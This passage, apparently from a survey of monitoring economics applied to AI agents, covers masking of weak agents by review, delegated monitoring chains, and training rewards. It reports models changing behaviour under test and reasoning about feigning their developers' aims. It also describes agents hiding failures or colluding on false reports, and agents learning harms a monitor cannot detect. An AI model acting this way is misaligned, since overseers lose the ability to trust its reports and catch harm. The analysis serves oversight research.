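Azevedo's most useful point for a purchaser is that good results can hide a weak agent. Let q be the share of an agent's work that is correct before review, and c the share of its errors that a reviewer catches. After review, the share of correct work is

q + (1 − q) × c

In Azevedo's example, the agent gets two thirds of its work right (q) and the reviewer corrects 70 per cent of the errors (c), so 90 per cent of the final results are correct. The corrections hide how often the agent errs, which Azevedo calls *masking*. A purchaser who saw only the final results might give the agent more freedom or remove the reviewer, and the share of correct work would fall to 67 per cent. Azevedo recommends recording results both before and after review.

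To estimate the value of a monitor's information, a buyer has to know what would happen without the monitor. Records from a successful monitor can make it look unnecessary. The company would need some results from work that nobody had corrected, which Azevedo admits can be hard to obtain.

The model also gives a limit on what partial review can achieve. If the agent is right 55 per cent of the time, the reviewer catches 65 per cent of errors and the company's target is 80 per cent, the reviewer has to check at least 85 per cent of the work. To review less, the company has to improve the agent or the reviewer, or lower its target.

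Azevedo marks which results have a proof. The table gives the status of the main ones.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| A formula for the most information a system can transmit with a given amount of review | Proved, for reviews chosen at random and recorded |
| Review can hide a weak agent | Derived from the model's assumptions |
| More complex workflows reduce quality in a roughly straight line | Approximation for small changes |
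| A system can run unattended for a time equal to its quality margin divided by its rate of decline | Derived for steady decline, but about 20 per cent too high in simulations |
| Judging the agent by corrected results gives it 36 per cent too much authority | Found in a simulation |

The proved result assumes that the sender can encode information across a long series of tasks so that the receiver can correct some errors. Suppose an agent is right 80 per cent of the time, a reviewer catches 70 per cent of errors, and half of the work gets reviewed. On average, 87 per cent of the results are then correct, while the theorem's limit is about 88 per cent. A company that asks an agent to write software or answer emails usually has no such encoding, so it would get the average.

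Azevedo also applies the model to a reconstructed software project with 2,400 items. The reviewer's stage is 62 per cent correct before correction and 90 per cent after. The estimated quality limit of the whole process is 0.86. Subtracting the target of 0.75 and the complexity allowance of 0.046 leaves a margin of 0.064. With quality declining by 0.012 per period, the system could run for about five periods before needing human help.

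These figures show how to apply the formulas, but they don't come from a field test. The simulations use the same assumptions as the theory, and Azevedo's main experiments don't compare the method with strong alternatives. The model assumes that agents don't react to being watched, that reviewers always catch the same share of errors, and that errors at different stages are independent once the quality of the inputs is known. The last assumption excludes much of the damage from shared errors.

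The model also has only one measure of quality, so it cannot represent a purchaser and a user who disagree about which errors are worse. Azevedo compares masking with moral hazard, but a reviewer can mask an agent's weakness without anyone having a conflicting interest. Separate records can solve this problem of missing information, but they would not stop a user with different priorities from using them badly.

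#### Intelligent delegation

Tomašev and colleagues consider networks in which people and AI agents hire other agents. They propose that an agent should delegate a task only if someone can verify the result, and should divide the task into smaller ones if necessary. The parties would agree beforehand on how often to report, who could inspect the work and what would happen after a failure. More trusted agents would get more freedom and less supervision.

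Their framework includes a case close to delegated monitoring. Agent A gives a task to agent B, which passes part of it to agent C. A may be unable to monitor C directly, perhaps because B wants to keep its supplier secret. B therefore monitors C and sends A a signed report. A checks whether B is able to monitor C, for example by asking an outside body to certify B's methods.

A signature proves who sent the report and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that B looked at C's work or reported truthfully. A certificate can show that B is able to check the work, but B may still gain by hiding a failure. Suppose B would have to spend 10 to replace C's faulty work and would pay a penalty of 40 if A later discovered that B had hidden the fault. B gains by hiding it if the chance of discovery is below 25 per cent. A could raise this chance by planting tests or inspecting some of C's work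 itself.

The chain also lets B and C share the gains from a false report. Strulovici's result about chains of guardians suggests that another level of checking may not solve this. Tomašev and colleagues propose alternatives for some tasks, such as a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets one party prove that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the data. Such a proof can replace trust when the task is precisely specified, but it cannot show that an agent gave good advice or chose the right calculation to run.

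Azevedo notes that the framework has no formal bounds or theorems. It is best read as a list of what designers should decide, including who monitors whom. Whether the proposed markets, reputations and penalties would lead agents to report honestly is an open question.

### AI systems are trained, not paid

Economic models of monitoring assume that the watched party wants something, such as money or leisure, and responds to what it expects to happen. This fits the companies that develop and deploy AI but may not fit the AI systems themselves. Baum and colleagues accept the economists' description of delegation but reject the assumption that an AI agent has its own interests, which payments can align with the principal's. They worry instead that training may have given the agent the wrong dispositions or that its behaviour may drift.

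Tomašev and colleagues say that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda. But they point to experiments in which models changed their behaviour during tests or reasoned about pretending to share their developers' aims. They expect conflicts of interest to matter more when agents act for different people and companies. The conflict may then come from an agent's instructions, and a contract that rewards or penalises the agent's owner could still work.

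#### What carries over

To estimate the conditional value of information, a purchaser has to predict the user's default action and its response to each signal, but doesn't need to know the reasons for either. This prediction may be easier with an AI user than with a human one. A company can give a model the same case many times, with different risk scores and with none, and record what it does. By contrast, Agarwal and colleagues had to wait at least two weeks before showing a radiologist the same X-ray again.

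The results apply only to the version and instructions the company tested. The company should repeat the test after each update, because a new version may have a different default, which can change a monitor's value more than a change in the monitor's accuracy would. Fudenberg and Liang's limits on what a possibly misaligned AI may influence still apply, since they don't rely on paying the AI.

In the earlier example, deterrence worked because the contractor expected the compliance office to suspend it if it didn't run its safety tests. An AI agent would respond to such a threat only if its training or instructions made it take suspension into account. The company behind the agent would respond as the contractor did, so penalties are easier to justify for developers and deployers than for their systems.

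#### Rewards in training

The rewards developers use to train AI systems work differently from wages, which give a worker a reason to act. A training reward changes the system so that actions like the rewarded ones become more likely, whether or not the system wants the reward. The system also cannot refuse the job or demand extra pay for taking a risk, so the results about risk premiums and fixed fees have no direct equivalent here.

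A developer could still use a scoring rule as a training reward for a model that reports probabilities. The penalties could be large because a model can't go bankrupt. But rare failures would remain a problem because training would include few examples of them. Planted tests could supply more examples, though training on them might teach the model to recognise the tests rather than the failures.

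Monitoring can also change the behaviour of an AI system, as electronic review changed the mistakes tennis officials made. This is especially likely if a developer rewards an agent for low risk scores. The agent may learn to do less harm or to do harm that the monitor cannot detect.

Suppose training cuts the share of harmful runs in the company's example from 20 to 10 per cent. If the score works as well as before, the company's expected loss falls from 6.4 to 5.76. But if half of the remaining harmful runs now get the same scores as sound ones, its expected loss is at least 8.89. The company is then worse off than before training, despite having fewer harmful runs, because it can no longer tell which runs are safe and has to stop about 80 per cent of the sound ones.

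The company could not detect the problem from the monitor's own scores, since they would fall in either case. It would need evidence not used in the training, such as later records of harm or a second monitor. But a second monitor with the same blind spots as the first would show the same improvement.
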